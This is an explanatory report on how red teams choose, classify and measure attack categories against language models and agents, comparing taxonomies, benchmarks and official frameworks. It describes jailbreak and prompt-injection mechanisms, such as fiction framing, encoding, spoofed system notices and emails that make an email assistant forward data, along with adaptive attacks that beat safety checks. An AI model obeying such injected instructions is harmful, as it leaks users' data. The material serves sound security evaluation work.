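# How red-teaming exercises select and measure attack categories against language models

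## What red teaming is, and what counts as an attack category

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. To red-team a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, testers write inputs meant to make it do something the developer has tried to prevent, such as give instructions for making a weapon, reveal a stranger's private data or take an unauthorised action. The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside experts, paid members of the public or other language models. Developers use the results to fix the model before release and to decide which risks to watch afterwards.

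No red team can try every possible message. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate in *SoK* that a message of fifty tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) can take about 10²⁵⁰ forms if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Nearly all of these are useless to an attacker, but there are too many to check one by one for the useful ones. Testers therefore sort attacks into categories and sample from those categories, so the numbers they publish depend on how they sorted the attacks.

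### Red teaming and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that evaluators give to every model in the same way so that they can compare scores. Red teaming looks for failures that nobody has listed. A recent benchmark comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared tests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight models, first unchanged and then rewritten with published tricks for getting past refusals. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team took its attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing any, which suits a comparison but leaves unpublished attacks untested. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. One explanation that Maple and colleagues consider is that these models react to the look of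 a jailbreak rather than to the harmful request inside it. That kind of resistance may not carry over to an unfamiliar trick.

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out that low scores on a security benchmark reveal weaknesses, but a perfect score doesn't show that a model is secure, because its developer can patch it against the public prompts or train on them. In red teaming, one successful attack is enough to show that a failure is possible. NVIDIA's description of red teaming as manual work, based on interviews with dozens of practitioners, seems too narrow. Developers were already using language models to attack other language models in 2022, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods blur the border between red teaming and benchmarking. A script is doing red teaming if it searches for attacks nobody has recorded, and benchmarking if it replays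 stored ones.

### Harms, attacks and instances

One possible target is an office assistant, a language model that reads its user's email, answers questions about it and can send messages. Researchers call it an agent because it uses tools to carry out tasks. The six attacks on it below take their category names from PIAtlas, a catalogue by Damianakis and Psounis that also uses an email assistant as its running example.

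| Attack | Attacker | Attack category | Harm category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request framed as a scene in a novel | The user | Scenario framing (fiction) | Weapons advice |
| Request in encoded text | The user | Obfuscation (encoding) | Weapons advice |
| Email with a bare instruction to forward the meeting notes | An outsider | Instruction manipulation (plain command) | Stolen data |
| Email that imitates a system notice | An outsider | Structural spoofing (fake markup) | Stolen data |
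| Email that claims a manager's authority | An outsider | Social engineering (authority claim) | Stolen data |
| Email with the instruction in a rare language | An outsider | Obfuscation (language switching) | Stolen data |

A harm category is the forbidden result that the attacker wants. An attack category groups attacks that work by the same mechanism. An attack instance is one concrete input or conversation, such as an email with its exact wording. Changing the email to ask for the budget instead of the meeting notes creates a new instance in the same attack category.

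The harm an attack seeks and the mechanism it uses vary independently, a point that *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) made early and that MLCommons has built into its benchmarks. A request for weapons advice can be framed as part of a novel or written in an encoding, and either mechanism would serve equally well for a request about drugs. An evaluator who reports testing for weapons advice, self-harm and privacy has therefore named three harms, but may have used the same mechanism for all of them. Some reports mix harms and mechanisms in one list. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a 2022 summary of the company's first large exercise, maps what its caption calls clusters of attack types. Most of the clusters are harms, such as identity theft, animal abuse and misinformation, but one, offensive terms starting with a given letter, is closer to a mechanism.

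Two names for attacks recur throughout the field, jailbreak and indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do what its developer forbids, for example by presenting a request as part of a novel or by encoding it. In an indirect prompt injection, which people who test agents also call agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. This can work because the model receives everything as one stream of text. Damianakis and Psounis divide that stream into the developer's standing instructions *s*, the user's message *u*, and the data *d*, which holds emails, documents and tool output. The model should obey *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as information. The injection succeeds when the model treats part of *d* as an instruction. In EchoLeak, a real 2025 exploit of this kind against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an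 email could get data out of the system without the user clicking on anything.

Researchers disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injections. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) treats jailbreaks as prompt injections intended to evade a safety policy. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its aim, breaking the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding instructions the model should trust. On their view, the two overlap but neither contains the other. For example, a trick that makes a customer-service bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, while a forbidden request to a model with no instructions to override can only be a jailbreak. The second view looks safer for counting attacks, since under the first, a count of prompt injections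 would include every jailbreak.

Any such test also needs a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what they are trying to achieve. The outsider in the example can send mail but may not see what happens next. If that outsider had a private copy of the assistant to practise on, the emails would probably improve but stay in the same attack category. The MLCommons benchmark assumes an attacker who sends a single prompt and never adjusts it after seeing the reply, so its results do not apply to attackers who keep revising their prompts.

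Attacks are harder to classify by mechanism than the table suggests, because real attacks usually combine several. Across 4,663 attack templates, most of them from public benchmarks, Damianakis and Psounis found a median of two of their broad classes and three narrower techniques per template, and they give each template every label that fits. In the MLCommons methodology, Maple and colleagues allow only one label, for the dominant mechanism, so that categories don't overlap and success rates stay comparable between releases. As a result, their taxonomy currently has no category for a prompt that combines mechanisms too evenly for one to be dominant.

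PIAtlas does not classify attacks by how they arrive, so an instruction in an email and the same instruction in a calendar entry share a category. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes each injection along nine dimensions, including whether the text sits in a trusted place, whether the attacker has split it into fragments and whether an average person who saw it would recognise it. Nine dimensions with only two values each would give 512 combinations, so PIAtlas is much easier to work with. However, PIAtlas acknowledges that in many of the thirteen real incidents it examined, the trick that mattered was how the attack was delivered.

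### Known attacks, adapted attacks and new categories

A known attack is a published or previously recorded attack that the tester replays unchanged, such as a fake system notice copied from a public dataset into an email to an AI office assistant. An adapted attack comes from a known category, but the tester has reworked it for the particular model or defence. For example, the tester might rewrite the notice each time the assistant's filter catches it, until one version gets through. A new category is an attack whose mechanism is not in the evaluator's starting catalogue. The tester would find one if the assistant followed instructions conveyed through a feature of a message that no catalogue entry describes.

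Whether an attack counts as a new category depends on the catalogue it is compared with. The MLCommons methodology starts from English requests and leaves multilingual attacks out of scope, so an evaluator using it would count the email in a rare language as a new category. An evaluator using PIAtlas would call the same email a variant, because PIAtlas already lists language switching as one of eight techniques under obfuscation.

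Damianakis and Psounis, who built PIAtlas, collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier catalogues and found none that required adding a seventh class to their six. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built a catalogue with 507 end-points and found that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extended it. The two counts come from different material, but most of the gap probably comes from how broad the classes are. PIAtlas's instruction manipulation class includes any plain command, and every injection gives a command of some sort, so every injection fits at least that class. The absence of a seventh class is therefore weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. Damianakis and Psounis themselves call the six classes an approximation and don't claim to have proved them complete.

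A fine-grained catalogue can list the same attack more than once. Iyer and colleagues found a single method, an automated search for character strings that weaken a model's refusals, under 29 names. Researchers also group attacks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, while the interview study that NVIDIA summarises has 35 techniques under twelve strategies.

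Some catalogues have rules for adding categories. PIAtlas accepts a new class only if it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers, cannot be treated as a technique within an existing class, has appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and calls for a different kind of defence. The third condition excludes one-off attacks, but it would also exclude a red team's genuine discovery until two other groups had encountered it. A team can therefore find a new category, in the sense used here, long before PIAtlas adds a class. Under the MLCommons methodology, maintainers may add new entries but may not move old attacks between existing ones. Otherwise, a model could seem safer than last year's only because the set of attacks had changed.

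The test about defences is probably the most useful of these for deciding how narrow to make the categories. Suppose the assistant's filter decodes encoded text but reads only English. An evaluator who groups the encoded request and the rare-language email as "disguised requests", and tests only the encoded one, will not discover that the email gets past the filter. If one repair stops both attacks, grouping them does little harm.

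### How the term came to language models

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union, and that computer-security teams later adopted it for work that models an adversary. The first large exercises on language models came in 2022. Anthropic asked people to provoke harmful replies from models of several sizes and released 38,961 of the resulting attacks. DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, Gopher, and collected roughly 500,000 that drew offensive answers. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and recruited 41 in all. Microsoft had more than 20 of its own specialists test the same model, and later more than 50 test Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4. *What is Red Teaming?*, published by the developers'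 industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes several of these exercises and acknowledges that the meaning of the term was unclear.

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it, what the attacker should be assumed able to do or what to publish afterwards. These differences affected the findings. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested, while some expert teams had six months or more. The organisers of only three exercises published specific examples of harmful output. All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that it "verges on security theater" to offer red teaming as the answer to every risk.

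Their evidence is limited to six cases and to what companies chose to disclose. They credit all six with finding failures that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and their complaint is mainly that an outsider cannot tell what a given exercise would have found. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer, covering the version of the model, the threat model, the team and its resources. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still reports no consensus on scope or criteria. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), some practitioners described their job as simulating an adversary and others as something close to content moderation.

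### Coverage

Red teamers mostly want coverage, meaning a full view of the ways a system can cause harm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) names coverage as the primary objective of existing practice but notes that the field has no coherent theory behind it. Coverage is measured as a share of a list of categories, so the result depends on the list. If a tester runs only the six attacks on the office assistant, they cover five of PIAtlas's six classes (83%), six of its 34 techniques (18%), and about 5% of its 131 sub-techniques. They also cover two categories of harm, out of however many the evaluator chose to list.

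How attack categories are weighted matters as much as which ones are listed. Obfuscation occurs in about 5% of the public templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, so a test without it seems to lose very little coverage if categories are weighted by frequency, but loses a sixth if all six classes count equally. Neither choice is obviously right. The frequencies reflect what dataset makers decided to generate, which differs from what attackers use, and both differ from what does the most damage. An evaluator who claims broad coverage, or a high or low attack success rate (the share of attacks judged to have worked), has already chosen which categories to count and how to weight them, often without stating those choices.

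## How evaluators choose which attack categories to test

Evaluators build test plans from five main starting points: a list of forbidden outcomes, a catalogue of attack techniques, a threat model of the deployed system, a record of past incidents, and open exploration by experts. Many plans combine several of these. Each leaves out some attack categories, so a team that relies heavily on one tends to miss those categories.

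### Starting points for a test plan

The simplest starting point is a list of forbidden outcomes, because developers already have one in their usage policies. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes how Qi and colleagues took eleven categories of prohibited use from the policies of OpenAI and Meta and wrote harmful instructions for each. Every failure in such a test breaks a written rule, so the results are easy to report. But the list contains no attack categories, so a tester could send every instruction as a plain request and never try encoding it or putting it inside a story. General policies also omit harms that matter to only one product. In an example from OWASP's *AI security testing*, a car dealership may not want its chatbot to quote prices, since a quote might be legally binding.

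A catalogue of attack techniques describes how attacks work, which a list of harms does not. OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends starting with a catalogue when testing for prompt injection, a term it also uses for jailbreaks. Testers collect known attacks from a repository or a tool, check that the set covers the main strategies, and set aside attacks whose success they would accept. They then adapt the rest to the system and vary the wording and format. This approach misses unpublished attacks and any that the catalogue's compilers excluded. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) leaves out attacks on models that read images, and *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) covers only attacks that fit into a single exchange. Rawat and colleagues also warn that stored attacks often suit the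 model they were written for, so another model's resistance to them can create a false sense of security.

A threat model of the deployed system starts from what an outsider could reach. Verma and colleagues describe an attack by Pelrine and colleagues on a mock food-delivery assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and used functions to fetch menus, place orders and check whether customers were due refunds. No general list of harms includes a wrongly granted refund, and a tester would probably think of it only after reading the list of functions. OWASP recommends similar groundwork for any system that looks up documents before answering. In one of its tests, testers bypass the language model, query the search index as different users and check whether it returns documents that those users have no right to see. If it does, the system fails, even if the model would have declined to use them. The weakness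 of a threat model is that it covers only the components and attackers that somebody thought to include.

Past incidents show which attacks have worked. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques against AI systems, and worked with Microsoft to add entries drawn from incidents in 2023. In one of these, a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and extract the conversation history. MITRE (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, onto ATLAS to find "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. These are worth testing because blocking one would disrupt several attacks. However, incident records omit failures that nobody noticed or disclosed, and they are of little use for a product with no history. They also mix real attacks with demonstrations, such as PoisonGPT in the 2023 set,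 in which researchers showed that they could modify a model to return false facts.

Expert exploration can find harms that no list contains yet. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team, wondering whether newer models had become persuasive enough to run scams, linked a jailbroken model to speech software and built a working prototype of an automated scammer. In another operation, testers played users in distress, including one grieving a loved one and one expressing an intent to self-harm. The team is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. This kind of work is hard to repeat exactly, and what it covers depends on who takes part. The team tested a multilingual model, Phi-3.5, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model's refusals carried over surprisingly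 well from English, but the team could not say whether they would in languages with much less training text.

The choice of categories also affects whom to recruit. Verma and colleagues point out that journalists, ethicists and lawyers can carry out manual attacks through an ordinary chat window, while automated attacks need people who can program. A team's skills presumably affect its choice of categories too, since a team without programmers is unlikely to plan automated attacks.

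### Microsoft's scheme, applied to one case

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe them all with one five-part scheme. The table applies this scheme to a generative AI application that processes video.

| Part of the scheme | Meaning | Video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A video-processing application that uses generative AI |
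| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A hostile user |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the methods used in each | Scanning the service, exploiting a public-facing application, gaining higher privileges |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | An outdated video component through which a crafted file could make the server contact internal resources |
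| Impact | The resulting harm | Unauthorised privileges |

The team labels techniques with codes from MITRE's catalogues where it can. All three codes in this case come from ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and none from ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. Because the attack did not depend on any weakness in the AI model, a test plan drawn only from jailbreak categories would have missed it. The developers fixed the problem by updating the video component and isolating it from the network.

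Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, the last element in the scheme, and working backwards to the routes an attacker could take. They expect this to produce more findings tied to real risks than starting from attack strategies would. Testers can narrow the plan further by considering what the model can do and where it will be used. They have little reason to spend time on encoding attacks against a small model that cannot read encoded text, but a larger model may understand the encoding and follow the hidden instruction. The setting matters because the same model poses far greater risks when summarising patient records than when helping with creative writing.

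The actor in the scheme need not be hostile. In one operation, the team asked an image generator for people in everyday scenes without stating their gender, produced 50 images per prompt, and labelled the results by hand to look for stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. A plan based only on a catalogue of attacks would miss such failures because they occur without an attack.

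### Simple attacks and sophisticated ones

Much academic work concerns gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal values to calculate how to change a prompt so that the output moves towards a chosen target. These attacks usually require full access to the model and a lot of computing power. In Microsoft's red-teaming operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well and sometimes better. For instance, a model that read both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared inside an image.

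The most effective strategies often combined simple techniques against several parts of a system. In one operation, testers used handwritten prompt injections to learn about an application's internal functions and then to make it write and run code that extracted private user data. That result depended on what the application allowed the model to do, so an attack on the model alone could not have produced it. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend that testers prioritize simple techniques and attacks on whole systems.

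Their evidence for this is mostly experience. They give no success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same products. They also cite a 2022 study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 webpages that had probably evaded a phishing detector. The study found simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo, but the detector was not a language model. The stronger argument is that outsiders cannot see the internal values that a gradient-based attack needs in most commercial systems.

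The recommendation also depends on how much effort attacks take. Bullwinkel and colleagues say attackers prefer simple methods because most models are easy to jailbreak. Better defences could therefore make more demanding methods more attractive. Rawat and colleagues, most of them at IBM, likewise favour testing easy, likely and severe attacks first, because no budget covers testing every attack. They add that testers must still evaluate unlikely attacks with severe consequences, for regulatory and ethical reasons.

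### One email under four taxonomies

A team's test plan depends partly on how its chosen catalogue groups attacks. The four taxonomies below group them by different principles.

Lin and colleagues group attacks by the model capability they exploit. Their four classes are the tendency to continue a text, the ability to follow complicated instructions, the ability to generalise to other languages and ciphers, and the possibility of altering the model itself. Verma and colleagues group attacks by the attacker's point of entry, which ranges from the application's input box, through the programming interface and the data the model reads, to the model's internals and training. Rawat and colleagues, writing for practitioners, group prompts by style: direct instructions, encoded text, social manipulation, overloaded context, and optimised strings of characters.

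*Guarding the Guardrails* presents a taxonomy of attacks drawn from the literature and refined through a structured challenge. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The final taxonomy sorts attacks into seven families by how the prompt gets past safeguards, for instance through persuasion, obfuscation or conflicting goals.

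The first email in the office assistant example is a bare instruction from an outsider to forward the meeting notes. It fits into these taxonomies as follows.

| Taxonomy | Organising principle | Place of the email | Related tests in the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Capability exploited | Completion compliance, under context switching | Prompts that contain worked examples of compliance |
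| Verma and colleagues | Point of entry and access | Infusion attack, through data the model reads | Poisoned web pages, search indexes and tools |
| Rawat and colleagues | Style of the prompt | Direct instruction, placed in external data | Plain harmful requests from the user |
| Guarding the Guardrails | Mechanism, refined through a challenge | No exact place; closest to context ignoring or embedded prompting | Conflicting goals, or instructions concealed in files |

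Suppose the evaluator has time to test only one attack from each class. The taxonomy of Verma and colleagues would require an attack that arrives through outside data, such as this email. Under the taxonomy of Rawat and colleagues, a plain harmful request typed by the user would be enough to cover direct instructions, so the evaluator might never test the assistant's inbox. The scheme of Lin and colleagues would suggest more ways to distract the model from its current task, but it would not lead the evaluator to try a calendar entry or a web page. Under any of the three, the evaluator could truthfully report having covered every class.

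Small changes to the email can also change its category. If the outsider told the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, Rawat and colleagues would file the email under social manipulation. Verma and colleagues classify an attack by the highest level of access it needs in planning or execution. They would therefore class the email as a training attack if the outsider used a model's internals to optimise the wording, even though it still arrived as an ordinary email.

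Results from Rawat and colleagues suggest that one sample per class is too few. They ran several safety filters on sets of attack prompts and measured how many each filter caught. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 81% of one set that they class as social manipulation but only 3% of another set in the same class. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught 1% of the first set and 79% of the second. An evaluator who tested only one of these sets would have ranked the two filters in the wrong order for the other. The experiment tested filters rather than whole assistants, but the same problem could affect any test that uses a few examples to represent a broad class.

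A taxonomy can also reflect the people who helped to build it, as the Sapienza challenge shows. Role play and fiction appeared in 696 of the conversations, about half. The highest success rate, 23.5%, came from 51 conversations that relied mainly on triggers found earlier by automated search. The researchers placed these in an auxiliary category outside their seven families because the students lacked the time and computing power to run such searches. Twelve successes are too few to show that automated triggers work best, but a planner who used only the seven families could overlook these triggers.

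### Official catalogues and rules

None of the main official catalogues and rules specifies which attack categories to test or how novel the attacks must be, although some give testers reasons to go beyond known attacks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the broadest taxonomy. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index for generative AI has five headings: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain. Indirect prompt injection appears under the first three, because the same method can make a system unusable, corrupt its output or leak data. A tester who tries it only for data theft has covered one of the three entries. In one of the privacy examples, which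 closely resembles the office assistant case, a model in an email client forwards messages to an attacker's inbox.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a starting point rather than an exhaustive list. They argue that a defence's value depends partly on how it handles unforeseen attacks, so researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. This is the closest they come to asking for novel attacks, and they do not specify how different those attempts should be from earlier ones.

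MITRE's ATLAS changes much faster. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that a project with industry partners added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives a total of 170 techniques. If that figure includes sub-techniques, a plan that covered all of ATLAS in September 2025 would cover only about two-thirds of the larger version, so evaluators who claim to have covered ATLAS should give the date of the version they used.

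ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades help planners with small budgets set priorities, but a team that tested only techniques with the highest grade would again be relying on past incidents.

OWASP demands more of testers than NIST or MITRE does. For agents, it says testers should decide beforehand which layers to test, how deeply and with how many attacks, and then report every untested threat category as a finding. But it lets testers set the minimum. Its steps for prompt injection call for known attacks, tailoring and variation, but set no quota for new categories.

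The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety and security section applies to providers of models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, lists the four harm categories that the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Developers have to work out scenarios for each category and evaluate it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions red teaming as one suitable method, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people.

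The code is more specific about effort than about attack categories. The Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes an appendix that requires evaluators to use at least "state-of-the-art elicitation methods", meaning methods for drawing out what a model can do. Examples include fine-tuning, tools and prompt engineering. The methods must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. A developer who only replayed old prompts would probably fall short if likely attackers could do more. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also commits signatories to assess their safeguards continuously. In a sample safety framework based partly on the code, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour but sets no target for how much of it should be new.

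### The dispute over fixed lists

The main argument for a fixed list is that it lets outsiders compare and check results. Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teaming to go beyond benchmarks, but they accept that a common dataset makes models easy to compare. Vassilev and colleagues report that results on defences routinely can't be compared because researchers use different assumptions and methods. A list also makes omissions visible. An auditor can ask why a team skipped the encoding attacks in its chosen catalogue, but would struggle to check the work if the team reported only that experts explored the model for two weeks.

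Lists can also make a test more varied. Lin and colleagues note that automated searches often produce similar attacks, and suggest using known strategies to guide the search into different areas. Rawat and colleagues describe a method that does this with a grid of attack styles and harm categories. The method leaves fewer obvious gaps, but it is limited to the styles and harms in the grid.

The main argument against fixed lists is that testers who have to cover every listed category may spend little time on anything else. Rawat and colleagues complain that most red-teaming work uses a narrow set of harmful goals from one public dataset, often with as few as 50 samples. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly argue that a benchmark can measure only the harms its designers already had in mind. They also describe individual frameworks as "often overly restrictive" and encourage other teams to use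 parts of their scheme.

*Guarding the Guardrails* tested whether a taxonomy of attacks helps GPT-5 recognise jailbreaks. The researchers gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks from their challenge and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. The taxonomy helped in 13 cases and hurt in two, while GPT-5 missed another 18 either way. Although the task was to recognise attacks rather than to plan a test, the result suggests that even a capable evaluator overlooks attacks that a taxonomy would bring to mind. The test also favoured the taxonomy, because the researchers had refined it on conversations from the same challenge, so the gain could be smaller for attacks that work in ways it does not describe.

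## Three tiers of testing: known attacks, adapted attacks and new categories

Two evaluators can test the same attack category very differently. One might replay a stored attack once while the other spends a week adapting it, and both could report that they had tested the office assistant against indirect prompt injection.

No widely used standard appears to grade tests by how novel their attacks are. Some test frameworks grade prompts by sophistication, from a plain request to an elaborate encoding, but an elaborate encoding can be years old. The closest distinction comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. It contrasts tests that use a static set of attack strings with tests by an adaptive attacker, who changes strategy to counter the defence. This report's three tiers keep that distinction and add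 the search for new categories. The ordering is meant for comparing real practices, and a single exercise can span more than one tier.

| | Known attacks | Adapted attacks | Search for new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually runs it | Benchmark companies, developers, buyers | Government institutes, developers, specialist firms | In-house experts, outside researchers, contest entrants |
| Access | The ordinary interface | Repeated access to the target and its replies, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Anything from a public chat window to an unreleased system |
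| Time and budget | Low for each extra model, since a program can run the set | Often hundreds of attempts per scenario | Open-ended, from days to months |
| What it covers | The stored items | Listed categories, reworked for one target | Whatever the participants think of |
| What a pass shows | The model resists those items | These testers failed with this much effort | These people found nothing in the time they had |
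| What a pass leaves open | Rewordings and newer attacks | Stronger attackers and unlisted categories | Ideas that nobody in the group had |

The tiers describe only how new the attacks are, not how harmful they are. An old jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give weapons advice matters more than a clever new one that makes it swear.

### Known attacks

Known-attack tests take the least effort to repeat. Once somebody has written the items and a rule for judging replies, a program can send the whole set to every new model. Scanning tools such as garak, an open-source program that NVIDIA maintains, send large numbers of mostly stored attacks and check the replies for signs of failure.

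The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is a recent example of a fixed suite. The company, which compares AI models, combined four public evaluations with one of its own, AA-Safety-Adversarial. Models earn points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refused everything would still lose points.

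With support from more than twenty other organisations, Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA and Microsoft on a taxonomy of harms in five risk areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index uses only a small part of the taxonomy, mainly offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The company picked harms that almost everyone condemns and left out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

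AA-Safety-Adversarial tests whether refusals hold under what Artificial Analysis calls "common adversarial techniques", and the company plans to add more sophisticated ones later. Its partners agreed on which harms to include, and the attacks seem to have been chosen because they are familiar. That is sensible for a first comparison, but it makes the index a test of known attacks. The company has also left malicious tool calls for a future version, so a model could rank first on the index and still forward meeting notes to an outsider.

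The index tests closed models through their developers' own services. It tests open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on local machines without separate safety filters. This imitates a motivated attacker, who can leave the filters off a downloaded model. A gap in results between a closed and an open model may therefore reflect the closed model's filters as much as its training.

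Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, has a larger fixed set for a single harm. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes 1,849 single-message prompts, all written by people. They cover eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. In September 2026 the company ran the set against six models. The worst, an open-weight model, gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%.

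A low overall failure rate can hide a weakness to one tactic. If the prompts are spread evenly, each tactic has about 92 of them. A model that fails on 1% of all prompts fails about 18 times, and if all 18 failures involved the same tactic, that tactic would work about a fifth of the time. An attacker who discovered this would use only that tactic. Reporting results for each tactic would reveal the problem.

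Fixed test sets often deliberately avoid attacks adapted to a particular model. For one of its evaluation datasets, Scale Labs had its red teamers write 91.5% of the cases from scratch without aiming at any particular model. A colleague who had written none of the prompts and seen none of the replies then selected the cases. These precautions stop the set from favouring one model over another. But they also make each attack weaker than it would be if someone who had studied the target had written it, so a good score is better evidence of a model's rank than of its resistance to a determined attacker.

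Failures on known attacks are more informative. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone with access to the model could have used it without developing an attack of their own. A red team that went straight to inventing new attacks might have missed it.

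### Adapted attacks

A person or a program adapts the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Government institutes work this way. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built attacks for a particular model in a test of agent hijacking. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI broke the safeguards of two of the four models for under $300 each.

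Anthropic has tested for prompt injection with both fixed and adapted attacks, using tools from the security company Gray Swan. *Gray Swan*, a reference page on the company's part in testing Claude Mythos Preview, describes two tools. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan maintains with the UK AI Security Institute, has 19 scenarios for comparing models. Shade adapts its attacks to the target and had up to 200 attempts in tests on coding tasks.

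Interpreting a success rate requires knowing how many attempts the attacker had. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, against 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far more resistant to repeated attacks. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on either reading.

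A targeted attack can often succeed against a system that scored zero in earlier testing, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Since mid-August 2026, the agent has run by default in Auto Mode, which replaces requests for user approval with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this mode's resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

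The two results are compatible. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of a larger pool of attacks, finding no successful attacks would suggest that fewer than about 4% of the attacks in that pool work. Repeating each scenario ten times makes its result more reliable but adds no new attacks. Rehberger's attack came from outside the firm's pool, so the zero gave no information about it. Heaton similarly concludes that such a score is usually a narrow claim rather than a dishonest one.

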